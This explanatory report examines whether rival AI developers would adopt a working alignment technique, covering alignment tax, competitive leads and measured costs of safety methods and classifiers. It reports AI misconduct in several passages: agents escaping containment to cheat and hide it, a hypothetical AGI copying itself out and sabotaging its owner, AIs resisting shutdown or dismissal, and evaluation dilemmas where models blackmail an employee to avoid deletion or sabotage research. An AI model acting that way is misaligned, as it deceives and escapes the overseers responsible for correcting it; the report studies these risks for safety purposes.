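# Whether Competing AI Developers Would Adopt a Known Alignment Solution

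## What the question asks

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. Suppose a paper published tomorrow describes a technique that achieves this for the most capable systems anyone can build, and every company or government project building such systems can read the paper. Using the technique takes some extra money or time, or makes the system perform somewhat worse. Whether competing developers would use it depends more on incentives, law and trust between rivals than on machine learning.

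People who work on alignment often don't say how a solution would get from paper to practice. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the usual picture, in which a team at DeepMind or Anthropic publishes "Alignment is All You Need", everyone implements it, and all ends well. *What if we solve AI safety but no one cares*, a LessWrong post, gives four reasons why companies might instead ignore a solution that leading experts had approved. They might think dangerous AI is still far off, find the ideas so hard that they apply them wrongly, expect to lose money or fall behind competitors, or have a new idea to try and not share the worry at all. One commenter replied that projects would probably use a cheap solution, if only as another box to tick on the product, and avoid an expensive one. The commenter feared most that the version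 in use would differ from the one in the paper.

### What alignment is, and why one failure could matter

The word "try" is central to the definition because it separates misalignment from a lack of skill. A system that reads a medical scan correctly but reports something else to earn a better score is misaligned, while one that misreads the scan is inaccurate. Real cases of skilled but misaligned systems now exist. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed their misbehaviour.

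Alignment in this sense does not require the intentions to be good. A system that faithfully serves a greedy company or a dictator counts as aligned. The *Category Mistake* essay asks "aligned to whom?" and lists users, shareholders, democratic majorities, developers and objective morality as conflicting candidates. That is a serious problem, but it is separate from the question here.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its abilities or acquiring resources without permission. The failure at full scale is a loss of control, in which this happens so widely, and people correct it so poorly, that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. This could happen without a single machine or plan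 behind it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, use an analogy, recounted in Lawfare, to explain why an AI might develop such goals: evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, but it produced humans who crave ice cream. Training an AI to be helpful could likewise give it strange goals, and a superintelligence (an AI far better than any human expert at nearly everything) might see little reason to keep people alive. If they are right, a careless developer could endanger everyone even if other developers were careful. Carlsmith allows that a developer could solve the problem too late, because a rogue AI is already loose or because more reckless developers hold too large a share of the world's power.

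Other researchers think failures will be survivable. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because current strategies seemed good enough, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, because new models need too much capital and progress has been too smooth. He concludes that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a danger of middling size in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), written after the Hugging Face attack. He warns that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

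How much adoption the world needs depends on whether it could recover from a single failure, which is disputed. If it could not, adoption by nine developers out of ten would be too little. If it could, each additional developer that uses the technique removes a source of accidents, and its systems can help contain those of other developers.

### Who the competitors are

Few developers are at the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, calls it largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models in the United States. Martin counts xAI among the top four. In China, the ability to build models is far more widely spread. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the names known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and many others maintain their own model families. Even Meituan, a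 food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, and within weeks the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

Dozens of companies could not settle on a common practice in one meeting, as three could, especially if they were based in rival states. These companies also compete on price, which matters for any technique that makes a system more expensive to run. *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly review from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max model cut the average cost of a task by about 60 per cent compared with its predecessor, and that OpenAI lowered the API price of its newest model by 20 per cent.

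### What counts as a known solution, and as adoption

A known solution is a technique that is assumed to work and that someone has published or could share. Some developers may still sincerely doubt that it works.

Standards for how well an alignment solution must work vary. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that does one huge, useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Carlsmith wants people to be able to safely get the main benefits of superintelligent agents. He distinguishes this from "fully competitive safety", in which the alignment tax, the extra burden of making a system safe, is so close to zero that a careful developer could keep pace with even extremely incautious ones. He also describes "adequately competitive safety", in which the tax is low enough, given the actual competition, that no loss of control results. That is a sensible goal but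 an awkward definition of a solution, because nobody could tell whether a technique met it without first knowing which developers would use it. In this report, a technique works if it aligns the systems that use it, regardless of which developers adopt it.

Adoption means full and lasting use of the technique on every system that would be dangerous without it. Announcing the technique does not count, and neither does applying a cheaper partial version. A company also falls short if it aligns the product it sells but not the internal system that does its research, or if it uses the technique for a year and drops it when a rival's model pulls ahead. The definition is strict because each of these would look like adoption from outside but leave a dangerous system running.

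The *Category Mistake* essay objects to the idea of a solution. It argues that alignment, like a marriage or an economy, can't be solved because people and circumstances keep changing, so it will need constant maintenance. A commenter answered that an automated system good at this maintenance would itself count as a solution. The thought experiment therefore survives the objection, but "lasting" becomes a more demanding condition. If the technique needs renewed work with every generation of models, developers must decide each time whether to do that work, under whatever competition they face then.

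### Two neighbouring questions

Much of the public argument about alignment is about whether anyone can find such a technique. Opinion has shifted towards yes, though not uniformly. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, replies that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models are not yet really superhuman. Whether companies would adopt a technique is a separate question. According to the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe, aligned AI is possible but that the world will not get it without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear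 reactors.

The other neighbouring question, which dominated the autumn of 2026, is whether developers should slow down. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. The statement noted that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On September 12, leaders of the four biggest American labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Martin describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side wants to hold back without assurance that the other will not exploit it.

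Slowing down and adopting an alignment technique put a developer under similar pressure, but they bring different benefits. A developer that slows down gains time and hopes to use it well; Amodei would use it to advance alignment. In the case considered here, that work is finished, and a developer that adopts the technique gets protection that works. A summary of the essay *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* lists three things security depends on: safety techniques, accurate evaluation of risk, and restraint in development. A known alignment solution would supply only the techniques. Developers would still have to judge the danger correctly, and they would also need some restraint if using the technique took time.

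### The textbook from the future

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, gives a long list of reasons to expect disaster but says that none of them makes alignment impossible in principle. He uses a thought experiment to isolate the role of knowledge. If we had a textbook from a century in the future containing every simple idea that had proved reliable in use, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. In his view, the problem is lethal because we have no such textbook and must succeed on the first try that really counts, since a fatal error would leave nobody to learn from it.

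Yudkowsky uses an example from machine learning to illustrate what the book would contain. A neural network passes numbers through many layers, each of which transforms them with a small formula called the activation function. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve. Training sends a correction signal backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies the signal by the slope of the curve. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so ten layers can shrink the signal to about a millionth of its size, leaving aside the network's other multipliers. ReLU, which replaced the sigmoid, is max(x, 0). Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so it doesn't shrink the signal there. ReLU is both better and simpler than the sigmoid, but researchers still took decades to discover, test and spread it.

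The thought experiment is useful for thinking about adoption because the textbook solves the research problem but leaves competition between developers in place. The "we" who build an aligned superintelligence in six months act as one careful builder, whereas a real developer would read the book knowing that its competitors had the same copy. A six-month delay would matter little to a company two years ahead of the field, but a company three months ahead could lose first place to a competitor that skipped the alignment work. Yudkowsky's own list includes this danger, with five other developers able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can.

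The ReLU story also suggests a more hopeful conclusion, which Yudkowsky does not draw. Researchers abandoned the sigmoid because networks with ReLUs trained better, not because a law required it, so the careful choice was also the selfish one. The ideas in the textbook would spread by themselves if they too improved results for whoever adopted them, but they might not if they were like seat belts, which add to a car's cost without making it faster.

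### The argument for expecting adoption

Amodei has the clearest stake in the hopeful view, since Anthropic's strategy rests on it. The company's founding theory, explains Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was that technical safety innovations, "once published, could be adopted by other companies". "Could" is a modest word. To get from there to "would", the argument needs five premises:

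1. The cost of the technique is bearable.
2. Developers gain from paying it, or someone makes them pay.
3. They can tell that the technique works.
4. They carry it through, on every system that needs it and for as long as it needs it.
5. Enough of them do so to prevent disaster.

The most familiar premise concerns how easy the solution is to adopt. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on shaping a model's behaviour through the text it first learns from, states the usual view that developers are likelier to implement a technique if it is simple to add and barely reduces the model's general abilities. Incentive needs a separate premise because a company may have no reason to adopt even an easy technique. Amodei's proposed incentive is a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and Amodei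 says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but considers the "top" that Anthropic offers woefully inadequate. That objection is much weaker here because the question assumes that the technique works. Mowshowitz also objects that a company leading such a race draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence, and this objection still applies. Competition can therefore improve or worsen safety, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that its effect has to be established separately for each setting.

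Because the thought experiment assumes the technique works, it is easier to overlook whether a company would believe it needs the technique and whether it would implement it properly. A company that thinks dangerous AI is decades away will see no need for the technique. A well-meaning company may still adopt something that shares only the technique's name. The LessWrong commenter compared this with software firms that try to become "agile" and end up doing the opposite.

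The number that counts as "enough" in the last premise depends on whether one failure is final and on what the adopters can do about everyone else. Another commenter on the same post expected the first project to use the technique and then gain such a decisive advantage that later developers would not matter. Yudkowsky likewise thinks that whoever first has an aligned and powerful AI must use it to stop others from building an unaligned one. Either outcome would protect the world without general adoption, because one project could overrule the rest. Sceptics expect adopters to fall behind instead. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom)* argues that without regulation, cautious labs would adopt safety work and slow down while reckless ones sped ahead.

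The argument fails if any of its five premises fails, and the following sections test them. The conclusion can be doubtful even if each premise is likely. If each premise has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of adoption is about 59 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, it is about 33 per cent.

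## What adopting an alignment solution could cost

The first premise of the argument for adoption is that developers can bear the technique's alignment tax, which is the added burden of building and running an aligned system instead of an unaligned one of the same kind. The burden includes money, and LessWrong's reference entry on the term also lists extra developer time, extra computation and weaker performance.

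### How the idea developed

The idea began as a claim about time in Yudkowsky's 2017 page *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. The page compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computers. One cuts every corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence, while the other hurries where it can but takes enough care to have more than a 25 per cent chance of success. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would normally take at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It would therefore need at least three years if the reckless project needed two, and at least twelve if the reckless project needed ten.

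Yudkowsky's evidence comes mostly from other kinds of engineering. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at 100 times the cost per line. Most of a rocket's cost goes into stopping it from exploding. An AI project would need similar precautions, such as a second AI to inspect the first, human approval of every major action, and longer tests. These analogies make it plausible that strict safety takes time, but they don't establish the 50 per cent figure, which Yudkowsky calls a normal working premise.

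A known solution would remove some of this delay. Yudkowsky argues in part that engineers who don't fully understand a system have to strengthen all of it, because they can't tell in advance which part will fail. Nobody knew beforehand that the O-rings, a set of seals, would be the part of the Space Shuttle that failed. A team with a working technique would know better where to put its effort, but it would still have to build the extra parts, run the tests and wait for approval.

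Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk, *Current work in AI alignment* (published in 2020), by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI. Christiano credited Yudkowsky with the idea and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Commenting on Christiano's post about the talk, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the tax applies to alignment and not to competence. Money a company spends on making its system read medical scans more accurately is therefore not part of the tax.

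Christiano distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it. The EA Forum's entry on the subject divides paying the tax into persuading individual developers to pay and helping groups of them to coordinate. Reducing it, in Christiano's account, means either advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or finding ways to align the kinds already in use.

LessWrong's entry describes two extremes. With "No Tax", the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With "Max Tax", alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the only choices are an unaligned system or no benefit from AI. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, rejects a similar extreme, the proposal to "do nothing", which is safe in itself but does not reduce the danger from everyone else's AI. According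 to the entry, reality probably falls between the extremes. Even a technique that meets its definition of "No Tax", with no loss of performance, could take months to apply.

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) expresses the range between the extremes mathematically. A neural network represents information as long lists of numbers, which one can picture as points in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to a direction in this space and that capabilities occupy a flat region, or subspace. The tax rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection, or shadow, on the capability subspace. For a direction of length 1 at an angle θ to the subspace, that is cos²θ. At 90 degrees the rate is zero, because a change in safety does not affect capabilities. At 60 degrees it is 0.25, and at zero degrees it is 1, because every change in safety is also a change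 in capability. The formula depends on the assumption that such simple directions exist, and it covers only performance, not launch delays.

### Kinds of cost

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, described three costs of aligning a model. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who judge the model's answers. Leike thinks most of this cost does not depend on the size of the model, so it should matter less to a developer whose models are already very expensive. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release. A performance tax is any loss of ability compared with the unaligned model.

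Leike suggests expressing lost performance as the extra computing needed to make up for it. If the aligned model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match the unaligned one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the three extra attempts make the tax 30 per cent. (Leike gives 40 per cent, which counts the first attempt as well.) This method quantifies the loss in quality, but it works only where more attempts help, and for some abilities they may not.

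The cost of alignment could be concentrated in a small share of tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using expensive, very safe agents only for the tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which are less than 1 per cent of the total. If such an agent cost ten times as much as an ordinary one and handled 1 per cent of the work, the average cost would rise by only 9 per cent. But the developer would have to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance, which is hard if a misaligned system can do damage during a task that looks routine.

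Customers quickly notice when a system refuses their requests. Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose safety restrictions interfered with some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and attracted more users, although Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways. Refusing requests is not the same as alignment, because a system that refuses nothing may be doing exactly what its users intend. But a developer that adds refusals along with alignment will still lose the customers who dislike being refused.

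Adopting the solution could also expose a developer's secrets. If using the technique properly meant letting outsiders inspect a model or telling rivals how the company trains it, the rivals might catch up even if the developer didn't slow down. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* lists good secrecy among the things a careful group needs, since otherwise it would immediately lose any technical lead. But secrecy also limits a developer's options. Yudkowsky's careful project, for example, can't rent computers from Amazon, partly because it doesn't trust Amazon with its code.

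Hubinger divides these costs by stage. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure "without completely throwing away that lead". Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

Imitative amplification, one of the proposals Hubinger examines, could prove uncompetitive either in training or in what the finished system can do. In this method, a person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate their joint answers, and the process repeats. An overseer inspects the model along the way for deception and other catastrophic behaviour. Training would be uncompetitive if models hardly ever passed the inspection, for instance because their workings were too obscure to check. The finished system would be uncompetitive if important problems required insights that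 people cannot break down into smaller steps. Hubinger expects the method to train competitively for tasks such as general decision-making but not for fine motor control, so it might suit a company that sells office software but leave a robot maker unable to compete.

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes competitiveness in performance, cost and date, and shows that their importance depends on the kind of competition. In one scenario, an AI that reaches a certain level improves so fast that its owner gains decisive power. A project that finishes 100 days late then loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. In another scenario, AI takes over the economy gradually over several decades. A delay of 100 days hardly matters there, but a system that is permanently more expensive or less capable will lose ground. Whether developers can accept a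 given penalty in performance, cost or date therefore depends partly on how quickly AI transforms the world, which is disputed.

### Delay, repetition and the lead

A developer can bear a one-time cost much more easily than one that recurs with every model. In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt calls the two cases "once-and-done" and "ongoing" problems. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of sending messages over noisy lines, and engineers have applied them with little effort ever since. Computer security needs continual work because each advance in computing opens new ways to attack. Most real problems are a mixture of the two, and even error-correcting codes always use a little of the line's capacity.

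Cotton-Barratt measures the tax as spending on safety divided by spending on capabilities, and expects it to rise to a peak and later settle at a steady level. The height of the peak probably matters most for whether developers can agree to pay. A tax that never exceeded 0.1 per cent of capabilities spending would be fairly easy to manage, while one that peaked at 1,000 times capabilities spending would need very serious coordination. Some of the spending at the peak is for research into how to make systems safe. If a solution were already known, that research would be done, and a developer would mainly face the cost of applying the solution.

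Alignment work that must be repeated for each generation of AI systems can still be affordable if its base cost is small. Leike gives the example of AI systems that do the alignment work for the next generation, at a base computing cost of 1 per cent of that generation's development cost. A tax of 1,000 per cent on the work would add 10 percentage points, for a total of 11 per cent. This calculation no longer holds if each generation has a higher performance tax than the last, because the taxes then compound.

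Delay is harder for a company to absorb than expense, because it can raise more money but can't recover lost time. How much a delay matters depends on its size relative to the developer's lead over its nearest rival. As an illustration, suppose that a technique adds three months to each generation of models, and that a developer using it starts six months ahead of a rival that skips it. Both would otherwise work at the same speed. The table shows the developer's lead in months, and negative numbers mean the rival is ahead.

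| Case | At the start | After one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month lead, delay in every generation | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| One-month lead, delay in every generation | 1 | −2 | −5 | −8 |
| Six-month lead, delay only once | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the technique delays every generation by three months, the six-month lead is gone after two generations, and a developer that starts one month ahead is two months behind after the first. If the delay happens only once, the six-month lead shrinks to three months. A three-month delay is plausible because Yudkowsky's figure of 50 per cent would add that much to a generation that otherwise took six months. If the rival used the technique too, both would slow down equally and the lead would stay at six months.

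People who plan for these situations assume leads of about this size. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by the political will they require and the time they provide for safety work. Strong international cooperation could provide ten years, action by the US government one to three years, and a leading company acting alone two to nine months. If each generation were delayed by three months, a company with a two-month lead would fall behind after one generation, and a company with a nine-month lead would use up its lead after three.

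The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company would spend most of its lead on a single safety pause and keep some in reserve, because the AIs that then took over the work would also need time to proceed safely. The plan thus treats alignment largely as a one-off delay, but warns that a leader with too high a safety tax afterwards could still be outcompeted. The *Brainstorm* essay calls for a careful group to have a lead of more than a year. All these figures are planners' assumptions, and a company can't be sure of its own lead if its rivals keep their best models secret.

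### Compared with what?

Every measure of the tax compares an aligned system with an unaligned one, and the result depends heavily on which unaligned system one chooses. A language model that has had only its initial training on large amounts of text is a poor choice. Leike says such models are hard to use because they aren't trying to help, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. Alignment had a negative tax relative to the raw model, since it produced the better product.

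But rivals sell systems aligned enough to please customers, not raw models, and a developer deciding whether to adopt a further technique would compare its product with those systems. The relevant tax is the cost of going from the partly aligned product it would otherwise sell to a fully aligned one. That tax may well be positive even if the first steps of alignment were profitable.

The comparison is stranger when the unaligned system is dangerous to its owner. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) imagine a company, Alpha, that spends a trillion dollars on an AI called Alice. Alice escapes by copying itself onto the internet. In the simple version of the story, the escaped copy wins because it has no alignment tax. Xu and Shulman doubt this, because Alpha starts with 100 to a million times more resources than the copy, and only a very large tax could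 close that gap.

Alice carries its own design, which may give it another source of power. A competitor might pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion for that design. If one did, Alpha would have spent a trillion dollars to equip a rival, so the unaligned system is not the cheap option even for a company that cares only about profit.

Kokotajlo objected in a comment that the copy of Alice still inside Alpha might refuse to cooperate or quietly sabotage the company, and that perhaps no amount of money could make it work fully for its owner. LessWrong calls this a "Max Tax", and assuming a known solution rules it out. Kokotajlo's other objection still applies. Even if Alpha could pay to align its copy, the work might cause a delay that could be fatal in a direct contest with the escaped copy, so the technique is worth far more to Alpha before the escape than after it.

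A developer might choose an unaligned system, even though it can be a bad bargain, because it has to choose before it knows how the system will turn out. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* observes that companies often wish after an embarrassing failure that they had taken precautions. Beforehand, they think more about a faster rival and the possibility that the precautions will prove unnecessary. A three-month delay is easier for a company to measure than the chance that its system will turn against it.

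Experience might correct the estimate, but perhaps too late. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* expects safety to become critical to the usefulness of AI agents as they take on more serious work, but warns that markets take time to adapt. In 2021, Christiano described a worse case to the podcast host Daniel Filan, in which machines do nearly all the important thinking and misaligned AI would be like having ten bad employees for every human. People might be unable to dismiss these AIs, because no one else could do the work as efficiently and the AIs could by then prevent their own dismissal.

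## What safety techniques have cost so far

The previous section's examples assumed delays, but researchers have measured some drawbacks of safety techniques that developers already use, mostly lower test scores, extra computing and wrongly refused requests. Many of the figures are for safeguards against misuse, which stop people from getting dangerous help from an AI system, such as instructions for making a weapon. Alignment concerns what the system itself tries to do. A developer may need both, but evidence that a misuse safeguard has only small drawbacks is not evidence that the same is true of alignment.

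### Early language models

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether a very simple alignment technique lowered models' test scores. They wrote a prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, placed it in front of every request, and compared scores with and without it. Their models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

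On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt lowered the scores of small models, presumably because it confused them, but raised the scores of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy at every model size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores far more than the prompt did.

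Whenever it was used, the 4,600-word prompt also took up more than half of the text that the models could take in at once. Askell and colleagues avoided this by training a model to behave without the prompt as it had with it. Human judges preferred the version with the full prompt only about 53 per cent of the time, so the training sacrificed little quality. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still have significant drawbacks.

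*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked answers from the models. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used its predictions as a reward in further training of GPT-3. The contractors much preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but it scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests.

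To recover the lost performance, the researchers mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. The combined training maximised, on average,

R − β log(π/π₀) + γ log P

Here R is the predicted human rating of an answer. The second term penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. In that term, π is the model's current probability of giving the answer, and π₀ is its probability at the start. P is the probability that the model assigns to a passage of the original text, so the third term rewards it for retaining what it learned from that text. OpenAI also tried raising β alone, but on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even 100 times the usual value did not restore the scores. Adding the third term worked much better, as the scores of the largest models show. These models had 175 billion parameters and were given a few worked examples before each question.

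| Test (higher is better) | GPT-3 | Human feedback alone | Human feedback and original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The original text removed the whole loss on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of the loss on the other two tests. But when the models saw no worked examples, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the original text raised it only to 15.2. The size of an alignment tax can therefore depend on how the tester asks the questions.

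The remedy doubled the time this stage of training took and slightly reduced the improvement in honesty. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers to 25 per cent of the questions. Human feedback alone raised this to 75 per cent, but adding the original text lowered it to 69 per cent. Still, the final training run used only 1.6 per cent as much computing as GPT-3's original training. OpenAI considered this good news for adoption, because "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

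### Reasoning models

Developers train newer models to write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues found that this training made a model better at reasoning but less safe, and that safety training afterwards made it safe again but worse at reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Huang and colleagues tried two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more.

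Some of this loss seems to come from crude training methods, because other researchers have reduced it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts. One group got a better trade-off by using safety examples with shorter reasoning. Another left the parameters that matter most for reasoning unchanged during safety training. According to the survey, such methods had reduced the loss to a slight one as of September 2025.

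*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper from November 2026, presents a method meant to avoid the loss altogether. The model first learns to reason about safety. The researchers then select training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally reward the model for answers that meet several checkable criteria. The paper defines the tax by the difference

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

where J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterwards. If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop; otherwise there is no tax. This definition isolates the effect of safety training on reasoning, but it leaves out time and computing.

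Much of the safety training in these studies teaches models to refuse harmful questions, so the results are better evidence of the cost of preventing misuse than of the cost of alignment.

### Filters against misuse

The most detailed figures from a commercial product concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate AI models that read conversations with Claude, the company's main model, and block those that would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that the first version added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run Claude and raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations.

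Sharma and colleagues presented the system as practical and its drawbacks as moderate. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same drawbacks had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. This is useful evidence about what developers will tolerate, because Anthropic takes the risk of misuse seriously and still found an overhead of about a quarter and a few extra refusals per thousand conversations an obstacle in daily use.

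The new system needs much less computation because it avoids running a second large model on every conversation. It starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude computes anyway while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues compare the two approaches using Google's Gemma models. For each token (a word or part of a word), a probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations, while a separate classifier based on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In Anthropic's system, the probe passes only the most suspicious 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier.

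The table compares four designs. The first is a rebuilt version of the earlier system, and its computing cost is set at 100.

| Design | Computing cost | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system: separate checks of request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

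The final figure of 3.5 is a percentage of the earlier system's cost, not of the cost of running Claude. If the earlier system still added about 24 per cent to Claude's running cost, the new one would add less than 1 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because the two systems guarded different versions of Claude.

Cunningham and colleagues' system refused 0.05 per cent of requests, or one in 2,000, which is about a third less than the 0.073 per cent refused by the rebuilt earlier system. They contrast their rate with the 0.38 per cent in the earlier paper, but that is a less close comparison and makes the improvement look larger. The effect also differs between users. The probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist might notice refusals that a novelist would not. Development also required testers to spend an estimated 1,736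 hours trying to break the final system.

These filters do not change what Claude is trying to do. The same design might also detect misaligned actions using little compute, since most of what a model does is harmless and a probe could dismiss it quickly. But developers have to train a probe on examples of what it should catch. They can produce plenty of dangerous chemistry questions, but realistic examples of a model secretly working against its developer are probably much harder to create.

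### Readable reasoning

A developer can sometimes catch a misaligned plan by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The developer gives up almost nothing for this safeguard as long as the model has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. If the model could do as well or better without writing it out, the developer would have to pay for the extra writing or accept a less capable model.

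No one has established how much performance a developer gives up by keeping a model's reasoning readable. To measure this, researchers would need to train two versions of the same model, one to keep its reasoning readable and one only for results, and compare what each could do for the same money. The available evidence shows only that the loss is likely to grow. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models become able to do more without written reasoning, developers that require it give up more performance, and competitors that don't require it gain a larger advantage.

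A developer could instead inspect the model's internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, has shifted towards this from its long-term project of fully explaining neural networks. Reading a model's internal numbers can take very little computing, as the misuse filters show. The larger demand is likely to be on researchers' time, some of which would otherwise go to long-term work.

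### How far alignment training carries over

The cost of alignment training also depends on how well it generalises, or how far good behaviour carries over to situations outside the training. If it generalises poorly, a developer must pay for new training whenever it puts a model to a new use.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Anthropic that used fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had often behaved badly. In one, a model learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the employee. Other dilemmas give the model a reason to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

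The team tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which an AI had a similar opportunity to misbehave and did not take it. About 10,000 examples, totalling some 30 million tokens, reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma brought the same improvement as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and when the team left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent. The technique can therefore work with little data, but someone first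 has to discover which data to use.

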